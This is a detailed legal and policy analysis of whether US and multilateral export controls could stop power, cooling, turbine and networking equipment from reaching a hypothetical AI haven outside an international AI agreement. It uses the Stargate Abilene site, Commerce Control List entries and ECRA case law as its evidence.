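# Can export-control law stop commodity power, cooling and network equipment from reaching an AI haven?

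## What equipment is at issue, and how do export controls work?

An export control is a law that lets a government forbid a sale to a foreign buyer, or allow it only under a license. Since October 2022 the United States has used tighter controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. It later extended these controls to countries that might pass the chips on, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes. A data center also needs transformers, switchgear (the equipment that connects and interrupts electric power), network switches (which route data between computers), cooling equipment and often gas turbines. Hospitals, factories and power companies buy the same kinds of equipment, and export-control lists leave most of it out.

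That omission could matter if states ever signed an agreement to limit AI development. An AI haven is a country outside such an agreement that hosts data centers for developers who want to escape the limits. Havens are hypothetical, since such agreements exist only as proposals. The question is whether supplier countries, those whose firms make the equipment, could lawfully block its sale to a haven.

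Withholding chips may not be enough. Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that smugglers have already carried controlled chips into China, and that Chinese investment in chipmaking could eventually create a supply the United States does not control. Egan also describes non-democratic countries with plenty of energy, capital and flexible rules that want to build data centers on the largest scale. Such a country might own a stock of chips before any agreement begins, but it would still have to power and cool them, and a large transformer is much harder to smuggle than a chip. Substations and transformers are hard to get even in Texas, according to Texas Standard's *Texas becomes the epicenter of OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate Project*. The weakness of controlling transformers is that far more firms and countries make them than make AI chips.

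### What proposed agreements say about countries that stay out

Most draft AI agreements include some penalty for staying outside them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, roughly as existing bodies audit countries for aviation safety. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI inputs to those countries. The paper's examples of such inputs are specialized chips and hardware.

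Two details of that plan would suit electrical transformers as well as chips. One is a "no undercut" policy, borrowed from existing export-control groups, which keeps a buyer refused by one seller from turning to another. This matters more for goods that many countries make, because a single willing seller can undo everyone else's refusal. The other is an optional rule that a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then enforce the restrictions by default and would have to use political capital to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

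A much more detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do mention power and cooling. They define "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. (A "power supply" in that sense may well mean the box inside a server and not the transformer in the yard.)

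Their export article, however, uses narrower terms. Members would by default deny any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Other advanced chips, those made with a 28-nanometer process or a finer one, could go to non-members only with authorization. Read broadly, the article might cover network switches, which contain such chips, but it would not cover transformers or turbines.

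The articles on enforcement return to the broader term, "AI hardware". Members who see credible evidence of work toward superintelligence may, as a last resort, take military action to destroy such hardware. Read literally, the draft would allow members to bomb a haven's cooling equipment but would not forbid them to sell the haven that equipment. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions and economic sanctions among the steps to try before force, and these could cover transformers. But in the draft they are a response to suspected dangerous work, and by then the haven might already have all the transformers it needs.

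Other proposals use looser language. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have signatories restrict outsiders' access to "high-end hardware". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a shared list of controlled countries for AI chips and "major components", but warns that such an arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later changes its mind. A lawyer could try to argue that either phrase covers an electrical transformer, though neither obviously does.

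Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and sorted their policies into categories. Three of the eight would control exports of AI chips, two would control chipmaking equipment, and one would control other kinds of chips. The comparison has no category for exports of power or cooling equipment. Five of the proposals do discuss electricity, but as a way for inspectors to find hidden data centers by their power consumption. The omission is understandable, because transformer manufacturing is less concentrated than parts of the AI chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and that one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines.

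### The path of the electricity and the heat

Electricity arrives at a large data center at high voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. It enters a substation at the edge of the site, where large power transformers lower the voltage from hundreds of thousands of volts to tens of thousands. Switchgear on both sides of the transformers can cut off a fault in a fraction of a second. Cables then carry the power to each building, where smaller medium-voltage transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Batteries cover the first moments of an outage while diesel generators start. In the server racks, power supplies convert alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

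Some sites make their own power with a gas turbine that spins a generator. The output passes through transformers and switchgear on its way to the servers. A haven with plenty of gas could therefore do without a power line, but it would have to buy the turbine and generator instead and would still need most of the electrical equipment.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. In the densest servers, liquid absorbs this heat as it runs through metal plates on top of the chips. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop that leads outdoors, where chillers (large refrigeration machines) or banks of fans release it into the air. The cooling plant therefore has to match the power supply. A site whose computers draw 400 megawatts (MW) has to remove about 400 MW of heat continuously, or the chips shut down.

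### One real site

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, gives an idea of how much equipment is involved. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which relies on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, the computers there had 421 MW of power in March 2026. Four more buildings had roofs but were not yet confirmed to be running. An earlier Epoch AI entry describes two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 gigawatt (GW), and chillers that workers were installing building by building. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites, writes that the campus uses dry cooling, which releases heat to the air without evaporating water.

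Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports that the developers applied to run ten gas turbines for "primary and backup power", five from GE Vernova and five from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* puts the plant at 360.5 MW, an average of about 36 MW per turbine. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, suggests the site might receive up to 29 GE Vernova units, but it inferred this from orders whose destination the company had not disclosed. Ten is the safer number, and Epoch AI saw five turbines in place and five under construction. The Texas Tribune also reports 62 backup diesel generators.

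These numbers are exact because they come from air-pollution permits, which turbines and diesel generators need since they burn fuel. Transformers need no such permits, so their numbers here are rough estimates. If each large transformer carries 200 to 300 MW, a 1 GW substation needs four or five. If each medium-voltage transformer carries 2.5 to 3 MW, a 421 MW computing load needs about 140 to 170. Both estimates exclude spares, and the second also excludes the cooling plant's power use.

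| Equipment | Units at Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Substations | 2 (200 MW and 1 GW) | Epoch AI |
| Large power transformers | about 4 or 5 for the larger substation | estimate from capacity |
| Gas turbines | 10 (360.5 MW in total) | Data Center Dynamics; Global Energy Monitor |
| Backup diesel generators | 62 | The Texas Tribune |
| Medium-voltage transformers | about 140 to 170 | estimate from computing load |
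| Chillers | several groups, no reliable count | Epoch AI |
| Switchgear and network switches | no reliable count | |

Anyone trying to deny equipment to a haven would do better to target the handful of large transformers and the ten turbines than the medium-voltage transformers. A medium-voltage transformer for a data center looks much like one for a shopping mall, and a buyer could collect 150 of them from several dealers without attracting much notice.

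### How export control works

The US system is a useful example because its rules also apply to a good deal of trade between other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

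An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made goods also qualify because they contain US parts or were made with US technology. BIS has the power to require a license for any item subject to the EAR, though not every such item needs one.

BIS then classifies these items using the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a class of goods and has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99. This class covers a very wide range of ordinary products, most of which are exported without a license.

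An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of approval, judge each case separately or refuse as a matter of policy. The same controls can apply to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and to transfers between parties within a foreign country. A company in Dubai that resells an American product to a buyer in Kenya may therefore need a BIS license.

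A license requirement can depend on four different facts:

- **The thing.** An entry on the control list covers the item because of what it is and can do.
- **The place.** The destination is under an embargo, or belongs to a group of countries for which that item needs a license.
- **The user.** The buyer, or another party to the deal, is on a list of restricted names or belongs to a restricted category. The best-known list is the BIS Entity List, and for many of the parties on it the license requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, EAR99 goods included.
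- **The use.** The exporter knows that the item will serve a forbidden purpose, such as a missile program.

A "catch-all" control covers unlisted goods because of who will use them or how. This is the important kind of control for commodity equipment, but it is harder to enforce when it depends on what the exporter knew. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that an exporter who ships to a party on the Entity List without a license breaks the law whether or not anyone at the company noticed the listing. Most use-based rules, by contrast, require "knowledge". That includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs. In July 2025 one exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty in the first BIS settlement to rest on this wider meaning of knowledge.

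One rule for AI chips combines several of these facts. It requires a license when an exporter knows that certain advanced chips are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* traces the rule to November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* says the rule applies wherever in the world the company's data center is. An AI haven presents a similar problem, because the developer and the building may be in different countries. But the rule covers only chips and certain related products, so it would not stop the same company from buying a chiller.

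BIS guidance from May 2025 mentions power and cooling as evidence of possible chip diversion. One warning sign for chip exporters, quoted by Morgan Lewis, is a data center that cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling capacity or space to run the chips it is ordering. Such a customer may intend to send them elsewhere. BIS also told exporters to look harder at data centers of 10 MW or more. In a policy statement issued at the same time, it warned that training AI models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in arms-embargoed countries. The statement added that a license requirement for those uses covers any item subject to the EAR, which on its face includes a transformer. But the requirement would not obviously apply to a haven that trained a commercial model for a private developer.

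### One transformer, with and without a license

Suppose an American factory builds a large transformer for an ordinary power company abroad. The transformer is subject to the EAR because it is leaving the United States, but the factory can ship it without a license if no entry on the control list describes it and the destination is not under embargo.

Changing one fact can create a license requirement. If BIS has put the utility on the Entity List with a license requirement for all items, the factory needs a license for the same transformer. If the utility is on no list but the factory learns that the transformer will power military-intelligence computing in an arms-embargoed country, it needs a license because of the use. If the utility resells the transformer five years later to a company in an embargoed country, that sale is a reexport and may need a license, even though the transformer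 has not returned to the United States. General Prohibition 10 also applies to other firms. It bars anyone from financing, storing, moving or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the rules with it or is about to.

BIS could also change the rules by adding large transformers to the control list, or by sending a single company a letter that imposes a license requirement. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter that required a license to export two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. It also notes that ECRA and the EAR stayed in force when the government abandoned a 2025 rule capping most countries' imports of AI computing power, so a later administration could use them again.

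A transformer made in a South Korean factory without American parts or technology is not subject to the EAR. Even if BIS added large transformers to its list, the factory could keep shipping them unless South Korea's government stopped it or the United States found a way to extend its jurisdiction.

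## Which of this equipment is already on a control list?

Apart from the network switches, almost none of this equipment is already on a control list. Morgan Lewis names the main data-center goods that US rules already control: supercomputers, advanced chips and products containing them, some high-bandwidth memory, and some servers. None of these supplies power or cooling.

The US list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and none of them is for power supply or refrigeration. The text in force in August 2026 is in *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each entry has a short code called an ECCN. In 3A225, the 3 means electronics, the A means equipment or parts (an E would mean technology, in the sense of know-how), and the 2 marks a control meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A 0 in place of the 2 usually marks an item agreed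 on by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods. A 9 usually marks a control that the United States adopted by itself.

Each entry also lists its reasons for control, which determine where exporters need a license to ship. If the only reason is anti-terrorism (AT), the exporter needs a license only for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. National security (NS) and nuclear nonproliferation (NP) controls usually cover many more countries. Exporters normally classify their own goods, and a given model may differ from the typical products in this table.

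| Equipment | Likely classification | Reason for control | Nearest exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | EAR99 | None | 3A611.y, if specially designed for a military item |
| Switchgear | EAR99 | None | 3A611.y, as for transformers; 3A228, for devices that act in microseconds |
| Industrial gas turbines | EAR99 | None | 9A002, if adapted for a ship; 9E003, for technology only |
| Diesel generators | EAR99 | None | 2A994, if portable |
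| Uninterruptible power supplies | EAR99 | None | 3A225 and 3A999, for high frequencies; 3A226, for very stable direct current |
| Chillers and liquid cooling | EAR99 | None | 2A992, for large high-pressure alloy pipe; 3A904, for cooling near absolute zero |
| Network switches that do not encrypt traffic | 5A991 | AT | 4A003.g, for equipment that joins computers into one machine |
| Network switches that encrypt traffic | 5A002, or 5A992.c if mass-market | NS, AT and encryption; AT only for 5A992.c | 4A003.g |

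### Power and cooling

Paragraph 3A611.y of the control list, part of an entry for military electronics, covers electric transformers and circuit breakers, but only if the maker specially designed them for a military item. Entry 3A228, "Switching devices", covers spark gaps and similar parts that act within about 15 microseconds, so it doesn't cover high-voltage circuit breakers, which are thousands of times slower.

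Entry 2A994 covers portable electric generators, meaning those that weigh up to 5,000 pounds and are on wheels, or that can travel in a 2½-ton truck without special preparation. A standby generator of 2 or 3 MW weighs many times that, so it falls outside the entry. Even portable generators need a license under this entry only if they are going to Iran or North Korea. A haven that ran on nuclear power would face a more serious obstacle, because entry 2A290 covers generators, steam turbines and heat exchangers "designed or intended for use in a nuclear reactor".

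Frequency changers, which convert alternating current from one frequency to another, are on the list because uranium centrifuges need them. Entry 3A225 covers only those that can drive a motor, have a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, run at 600 hertz or more and hold their frequency to better than 0.2%. Entry 3A999 covers the range from 300 to 600 hertz, but it requires a license only for North Korea, Iraq and Pakistan. An uninterruptible power supply, the site's battery backup, also contains a converter, but neither entry applies because its output is at the grid's 50 or 60 hertz.

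The drive that sets the speed of a chiller's compressor is harder to classify. At 600 hertz a simple two-pole motor turns 36,000 times a minute, and some compact compressors come near that speed. Under a note to 3A225, a drive built for industrial machinery is controlled only if it would still meet the entry's criteria after removal from the machine. The manufacturer of a high-speed chiller would therefore have to check whether the drive meets them, while the manufacturer of a large, slow chiller could be fairly confident that its product was EAR99.

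Direct-current power supplies may be the commodity equipment closest to being controlled. Entry 3A226 covers those that can deliver at least 100 volts and 500 amperes for eight hours, with current or voltage stable to better than 0.1%. One hundred volts at 500 amperes is only 50 kilowatts, less than a dense AI rack uses, and some new data-center designs distribute direct current at several hundred volts. Their power converters could easily meet the voltage and current thresholds. But servers do not need 0.1% stability, so a manufacturer could presumably keep its converters off the list by building them to a looser tolerance.

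The list controls one kind of cooling system for every destination. Entry 3A904 covers machines that can remove 600 millionths of a watt of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. These machines cool quantum computers, whereas a data-center chiller removes megawatts of heat at near outdoor temperatures.

Most ordinary cooling equipment is not on the list. Entry 2A992 covers stainless-steel and other alloy pipe with an inside diameter of 200 millimeters or more, if the pipe is suitable for pressures of 3.4 megapascals. Some large pipes in a cooling loop might qualify even though the loop runs at a much lower pressure, but they would need a license only for Pakistan and the usual AT countries. It is less certain whether the list covers the metal plates that sit on the chips. Entry 4A003 includes specially designed components for the high-performance computers it lists, and a plate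 shaped to fit one model of AI server might count as one. That plate would be the only cooling product visibly connected to AI, though a competent machine shop could probably copy it.

### Network switches and encryption

Entry 5A991 covers network switches and routers with ports faster than 33 megabits per second. Ports in current AI networks commonly carry 400 gigabits per second or more, at least 12,000 times that threshold, so the entry covers practically every network switch a haven would buy. But it controls them only for AT reasons, which would not stop the sale unless the haven were one of the few AT countries.

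Encryption can move the same product into a stricter part of Category 5. Entry 5A002 covers networking equipment that keeps data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, a threshold every modern cipher exceeds. Nearly all network switches use encryption for something, if only to let an administrator log in securely. A note to the entry therefore excludes routers and network switches that use published encryption standards solely for operations, administration or maintenance. A model that also encrypts the traffic passing through it is not excluded.

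A network switch that encrypts traffic is controlled for national security, but License Exception ENC lets exporters ship many encryption products without applying for individual licenses. Switches are the easiest goods in the table to restrict because BIS could make this exception unavailable for a haven without writing a new entry. Manufacturers could respond by selling a version without traffic encryption, which would be classified under 5A991 instead, so BIS would have to tighten both entries to achieve much.

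Another entry, 4A003.g, fits AI more closely. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of separate computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. An ordinary Ethernet switch is a poor match because it could equally serve an office or a telephone company. The entry better describes equipment built only to make thousands of AI chips work as one computer, although its exclusions could exempt some of those products.

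Transformers, breakers and chillers increasingly contain networked controllers, which also use encryption. The control list excludes devices for civil industry that use published standards to encrypt only measurements such as temperature or voltage. So adding a secure network connection to a chiller does not normally put it on the list.

### Turbines and the knowledge of how to make them

A finished industrial gas turbine is normally EAR99, but exporting much of the knowledge needed to make its hottest parts requires a license for nearly every country. Category 9 has entries for aircraft engines and for marine gas turbines that burn liquid fuel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) defined marine turbines to include industrial and aircraft-derived machines "adapted for a ship's electric power generation or propulsion". A turbine adapted for a ship could therefore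 be on the list even if almost the same machine was unlisted when used in a power station. The 2012 entry for turbine components, 9A003, was also limited to propulsion engines, so a spare blade for a power station turbine would probably have been EAR99 as well.

Entry 9E003 is different because it covers technology. It applies to what a firm would need to know to develop or produce certain "gas turbine engine" parts, and that phrase is not limited to aircraft. The parts include:

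- blades made from single-crystal or directionally solidified alloys that last more than 400 hours under a set stress at 1,000°C;
- cooled blades for gas at 1,420°C or more, and uncooled blades for gas at 1,100°C or more;
- combustors with certain liners for exit temperatures above 1,610°C.

Another paragraph covers methods of making the tiny cooling holes in such blades. The largest modern power-station turbines run hot enough to need these blades, so their designs would fall under 9E003 even though the turbines themselves do not need a license.

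The national-security control covers all of 9E003. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies a "significant items" control to much of the entry, requiring a license for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS's *Significant items* describes this as a control on hot-section technology for commercial aircraft engines. A turbine company could therefore argue that it does not cover power stations, but the national-security control would still apply.

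The technology controls only partly cover repairs. Controlled production technology stays controlled when someone uses it for an overhaul, but a note lets the manufacturer share maintenance documents for removing and replacing damaged units, up to whole engine modules. A haven could buy a turbine, receive instructions for changing a worn module and order the new module from the factory. It could not freely obtain the methods for making the blades, but it would have little need for them while the factory kept selling to it. 9E003 would matter more if another control cut off finished turbines, because it would slow anyone trying to set up a replacement supplier. Technology entries can also support foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad.

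### Why a transformer is hard to list

Control lists mostly use a measurement to separate sensitive goods from ordinary ones. For AI chips the main measurement is "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. One of the thresholds in entry 3A090 is 4,800, which a chip can reach by performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. This measurement works because chips that score higher are more useful for AI.

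Nothing comparable exists for a transformer. Its specification gives its power capacity, voltages, frequency and cooling method, and these are much the same for a 250 MW unit whether it feeds a data center or a district with two hospitals. A high power threshold would exempt the small transformer in a hospital's basement but still cover the large one in the substation that supplies the hospital.

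An entry could instead depend on what the equipment is designed or marketed for. A note to 3A090 already exempts weaker chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". That test is safe for chips because the note does not exempt any chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more, however the company describes it. A transformer entry would have no such threshold, so a manufacturer could escape it by changing its marketing. The nuclear entry, 2A290, also depends on intended use, but the buyer of a steam turbine for a reactor is easy to identify.

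The portable-generator entry suggests a more practical design. It describes a common product in broad terms but requires a license for only two countries. BIS could in principle list all transformers above some size and require a license only for the haven. Officials would then separate the hospital's order from the data center's when they reviewed each application. They could make mistakes, and a dishonest buyer could divert a transformer after delivery, but the entry could work without an AI-specific parameter. The United States also restricts some unlisted goods by customs code, without needing an ECCN.

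### What a Wassenaar entry would take

The Wassenaar dual-use list is the obvious way to control equipment from foreign factories as well, since many national lists are based on it. Its nine categories range from special materials to aerospace and propulsion, and it also relies mostly on technical thresholds.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives the criteria for adding an item to a control list. The item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities, which a footnote ties to the group's Munitions List. Members should also consider whether states outside the group can supply the item, whether members can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it.

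Large transformers would do well on some of these criteria because they are easy to specify by capacity and hard to smuggle. Evans (2009), in an Oxford thesis on the Wassenaar Arrangement, identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that states know whom to control, can control the transfer and can define the items. Defining the items is the easy part for transformers, if members are willing to cover all the large ones. But China makes large transformers and is not a member, so the group could not control the supply by itself. The military criterion is a bigger problem. The group exists to deal with military risks, and a haven's data center might train a commercial model that an AI agreement forbids without contributing to any weapon on the Munitions List.

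Members would then have to agree unanimously. According to a description published by the World Trade Organization (WTO), the group works by consensus and its decisions are politically binding, which means that they do not create treaty obligations. Russia is a member and has sometimes obstructed updates to the lists, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organization. The Center adds that members cannot veto one another's exports. Russia could therefore keep transformers off the common list, but it could not make Germany sell one. Any other member could also block the entry, including one with a large transformer industry.

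Russia has not stopped the Wassenaar Arrangement from updating its control lists. The group's *Control Lists* page links to a version that includes changes from the December 2025 plenary, and the group reported that month that its systematic review of both lists was continuing. Still, frustration led the United States and its allies to consider continuing without Russia. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks about a "Wassenaar minus one", citing an analysis by a Washington think tank. The group decides by consensus and can't easily expel a member that objects, so excluding Russia would probably mean creating a new group.

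Even a successful entry has no effect until each member puts it into national law, which often takes about a year:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) completed the US changes from the December 2019 meeting in March 2021. The revised entries included 9E003.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted decisions from December 2022 in October 2023.
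- The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the European Union's November 2025 update drew on the Wassenaar list of December 2024.

A haven could read the published decision and use the intervening months to order transformers.

Wassenaar members also adopted a common position on unlisted dual-use goods in 2003. Each member should require authorization to export such an item when the destination is under an arms embargo, either a binding United Nations one or a relevant regional one, and the authorities have told the exporter that the item is or may be for a military end use. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorization. The suggested definition of military end use is narrow, covering use "in conjunction with" an item on the member's military list. The position might cover a transformer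 for an embargoed country's missile factory, but it would not cover one for a commercial data center in a country under no embargo.

The same statement still lets members restrict exports for other reasons of public policy, as long as they take the group's principles into account. The group's 2015 guidelines on transit also recommend that countries have legal powers to stop unlisted goods passing through their ports when reliable information shows a prohibited military or terrorist use or some other security concern. A member that chose to act against a haven could cite both documents, though neither requires anyone to act.

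### Identical entries outside the group

States that agree can use that freedom to adopt matching national entries without waiting for consensus. The United States did this in September 2024 for quantum-computing equipment and some chipmaking tools, after Britain, France and others had introduced similar controls. The package included the cryogenic coolers in 3A904. BIS requires a license for these items worldwide, but License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls) waives it for approved countries that have adopted equivalent controls. A country that copies the entry therefore gets easier access to American products. The European Union followed in November 2025, when it expanded its controls on quantum and semiconductor technology and moved closer to the American position, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*.

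Supplier countries could do the same for large transformers and turbines. They could agree on a size threshold, write it into their national lists and require a license only for the haven, all without Russia's consent. But the waiver of American license requirements that encouraged other countries to copy the quantum entries would be a weaker reward here. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so the countries that make them would gain little from a waiver. They would need some other reason to give up the sales, and China would have to join them or at least decline the orders.

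## Do US statutes and world trade law allow controls meant to enforce an AI agreement?

US law almost certainly allows the government to block exports of transformers, turbines and chillers to an AI haven. ECRA, the statute behind BIS's rules, does not limit the kinds of goods that BIS may restrict, and it leaves courts little power to overrule BIS. It gives much less authority over services such as turbine maintenance, although emergency powers could cover them. World trade law is less favorable. A ban on sales to a WTO member breaks a basic rule unless an exception applies, and the exceptions fit a commercial data center badly. Still, a haven that won its case would struggle to make a large supplier country comply with the ruling.

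### What ECRA authorizes

ECRA's statement of policy, now section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows the government to restrict exports when necessary to further US foreign policy "significantly" or to fulfill "declared international obligations". Most of the purposes it lists for these controls concern weapons and military strength, but one is to carry out foreign policy and another is to carry out "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements".

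This wording would cover almost any form of AI agreement. A treaty would create a declared obligation, and a looser political deal like the Wassenaar Arrangement would create commitments. If the United States signed nothing, it could still treat denying electrical transformers to a haven as a matter of foreign policy.

The agreement's text would affect the argument's strength. The export article in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves out transformers, so a US ban on exporting them would advance that agreement's aims without fulfilling any obligation in it.

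Section 4812 directs the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items subject to the ...". The power covers chillers as fully as AI chips, because the items do not have to be advanced or military. It also applies regardless of the business arrangement behind a shipment, so once BIS had imposed a license requirement, an American developer could not avoid it by sending its own electrical transformers to its subsidiary in the haven.

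Section 4813 of the U.S. Code sets out ECRA's tools, which include a list of controlled items, a list of foreign persons and end uses, and notices to individual companies that they need a license. ECRA exempts a few exports by reference to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign threats. The exemptions mainly cover informational materials and donations meant to relieve suffering, such as food and medicine. Equipment for a 400 MW data center is very unlikely to qualify.

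### Which of ECRA's limits bind

An American transformer manufacturer that wanted to keep selling to the haven could cite ECRA's policy statement against the controls, but most of the relevant language tells officials what to consider without forbidding anything. The statement favors controls that several countries share. It also warns that one country's controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers sell the same goods, as they do with transformers.

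| Provision | Requirement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4811(1) | Consider the economic impact fully, and restrict exports only as far as necessary | Policy; officials judge what is necessary |
| 4811(3) | Evaluate the effect on US technological leadership and competitiveness | Mandatory ("must"), but no particular result follows |
| 4811(5) | Focus on core technologies and other items that could pose a serious security threat | Policy ("should") |
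| 4811(6) | Limit unilateral controls to specific security and foreign policy interests | Policy ("should") |
| 4811(11) | Use the authority only to further all the objectives in paragraphs 1 to 10 | Mandatory, but unclear |
| 4813(a)(2) | List foreign persons and end uses that pose threats involving weapons, terrorism, military programs or attacks on infrastructure | A duty to list these; no express ban on listing others |
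| 4813(a)(6) | Set up a process for assessing whether foreign suppliers make a control ineffective | A duty to have the process; no required outcome |
| 4821(c) | Notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR | Mandatory, but gives the committees no veto |

Paragraph 11 would be the manufacturer's best argument, because it allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, since no single control can fight terrorism, promote democracy and help NATO forces work together. A more sensible reading is that BIS must pursue the objectives as a whole and weigh them against each other when they conflict.

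Even on that reading, the manufacturer could complain that BIS had ignored the warning about widely available goods. BIS could answer that the same paragraph accepts unilateral controls that protect "specific" foreign policy interests, and keeping transformers from one named haven is a very specific interest. The complaint would be even weaker if other supplier countries adopted the control, because it would no longer be unilateral.

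Congress has written much stricter limits in the past. ECRA replaced the Export Administration Act of 1979. Under that act's main foreign-policy provision, found in the U.S. Code's *Foreign policy controls* (2000), a control expired after a year unless the President extended it. Before imposing one, the President had to determine that it was likely to achieve its purpose, given what other countries could supply, and that the United States could enforce it.

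The 1979 act also gave the President six months to persuade other supplier governments to cooperate. If that failed, and the Commerce Department found that buyers could get enough comparable goods elsewhere to defeat the control, it had to approve license applications that met the other requirements. A unilateral ban on transformers might well have ended at that point, because Chinese factories could have filled the haven's orders.

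An AI agreement would have made a large difference under the old law, which waived most of these conditions for controls that carried out a treaty or other international agreement. An agreement matters less under ECRA because Congress dropped most of the conditions. ECRA still calls for a "mechanism to address that disparity" when foreign goods undermine a control, but it does not specify what the mechanism must do, so BIS could keep refusing licenses while a foreign competitor supplied the haven.

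### What courts could review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend the final version in court if someone sues. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, nearly everything BIS does under ECRA is exempt from these requirements. One exception concerns penalties, so a manufacturer that shipped without a license could get a formal hearing before BIS fined it, though few companies would want to test the law that way.

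A company can still argue that BIS acted beyond its legal powers ("ultra vires"), but such claims rarely succeed. The most useful example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2022. The Commerce Department had put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. The company denied the accusation and pointed out that section 4813(a)(2) ties the list of foreign persons to weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure, and does not mention human rights.

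The court held that the company was unlikely to win and refused to suspend the listing. It relied on section 4813(a)(16), which lets Commerce take "any other action" that is necessary to carry out ECRA and not otherwise prohibited by law. Protecting human rights is among ECRA's foreign policy purposes, so the court saw no clear bar to listing a company for human rights violations.

The same reasoning would help BIS against a haven, because the list of purposes that includes protecting human rights also includes carrying out international agreements. BIS could therefore put the haven's data-center companies on the Entity List without showing any link to weapons or terrorism. The decision came early in the lawsuit and concerned one mill, so it does not settle how a court would treat a ban covering a whole country. A company challenging such a ban would still have to identify a "clear and mandatory"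 prohibition that BIS had broken. The D.C. Circuit compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass," a comparison the Supreme Court repeated in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, and added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs.

In the law-journal comment *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) reads ECRA more narrowly. Teter argues that courts should apply the Charming Betsy canon, an old rule that statutes should be read in line with international law where possible. ECRA would then authorize only controls that protect national security in good faith. Teter adds that ECRA covers items already within US jurisdiction and does not let BIS create new jurisdiction over foreign goods.

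Teter mainly objects to a rule that can forbid a foreign company from selling even an ordinary car or robot vacuum to certain parties on the Entity List. Most of the argument is much weaker for a transformer shipped from a US factory, where US jurisdiction is clear. Teter also accepts unilateral controls on a narrow list of dangerous entities or products, and a ban on selling large transformers to one haven would be much closer to that than to a worldwide ban on consumer goods. Teter considers a successful lawsuit unlikely even against the broad rule.

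In practice, the main restraint on BIS would be political. Manufacturers could lobby the Senate banking and House foreign affairs committees, which receive advance notice of amendments. But BIS could probably send a notice to a single company without telling the committees first, because such a notice is not an amendment.

### The gap over services

A gas turbine needs regular inspection and repair, which its owner often buys from the manufacturer under a long-term contract. Denying maintenance could hurt a haven that already had its turbines, but ECRA gives BIS much less power over maintenance than over goods.

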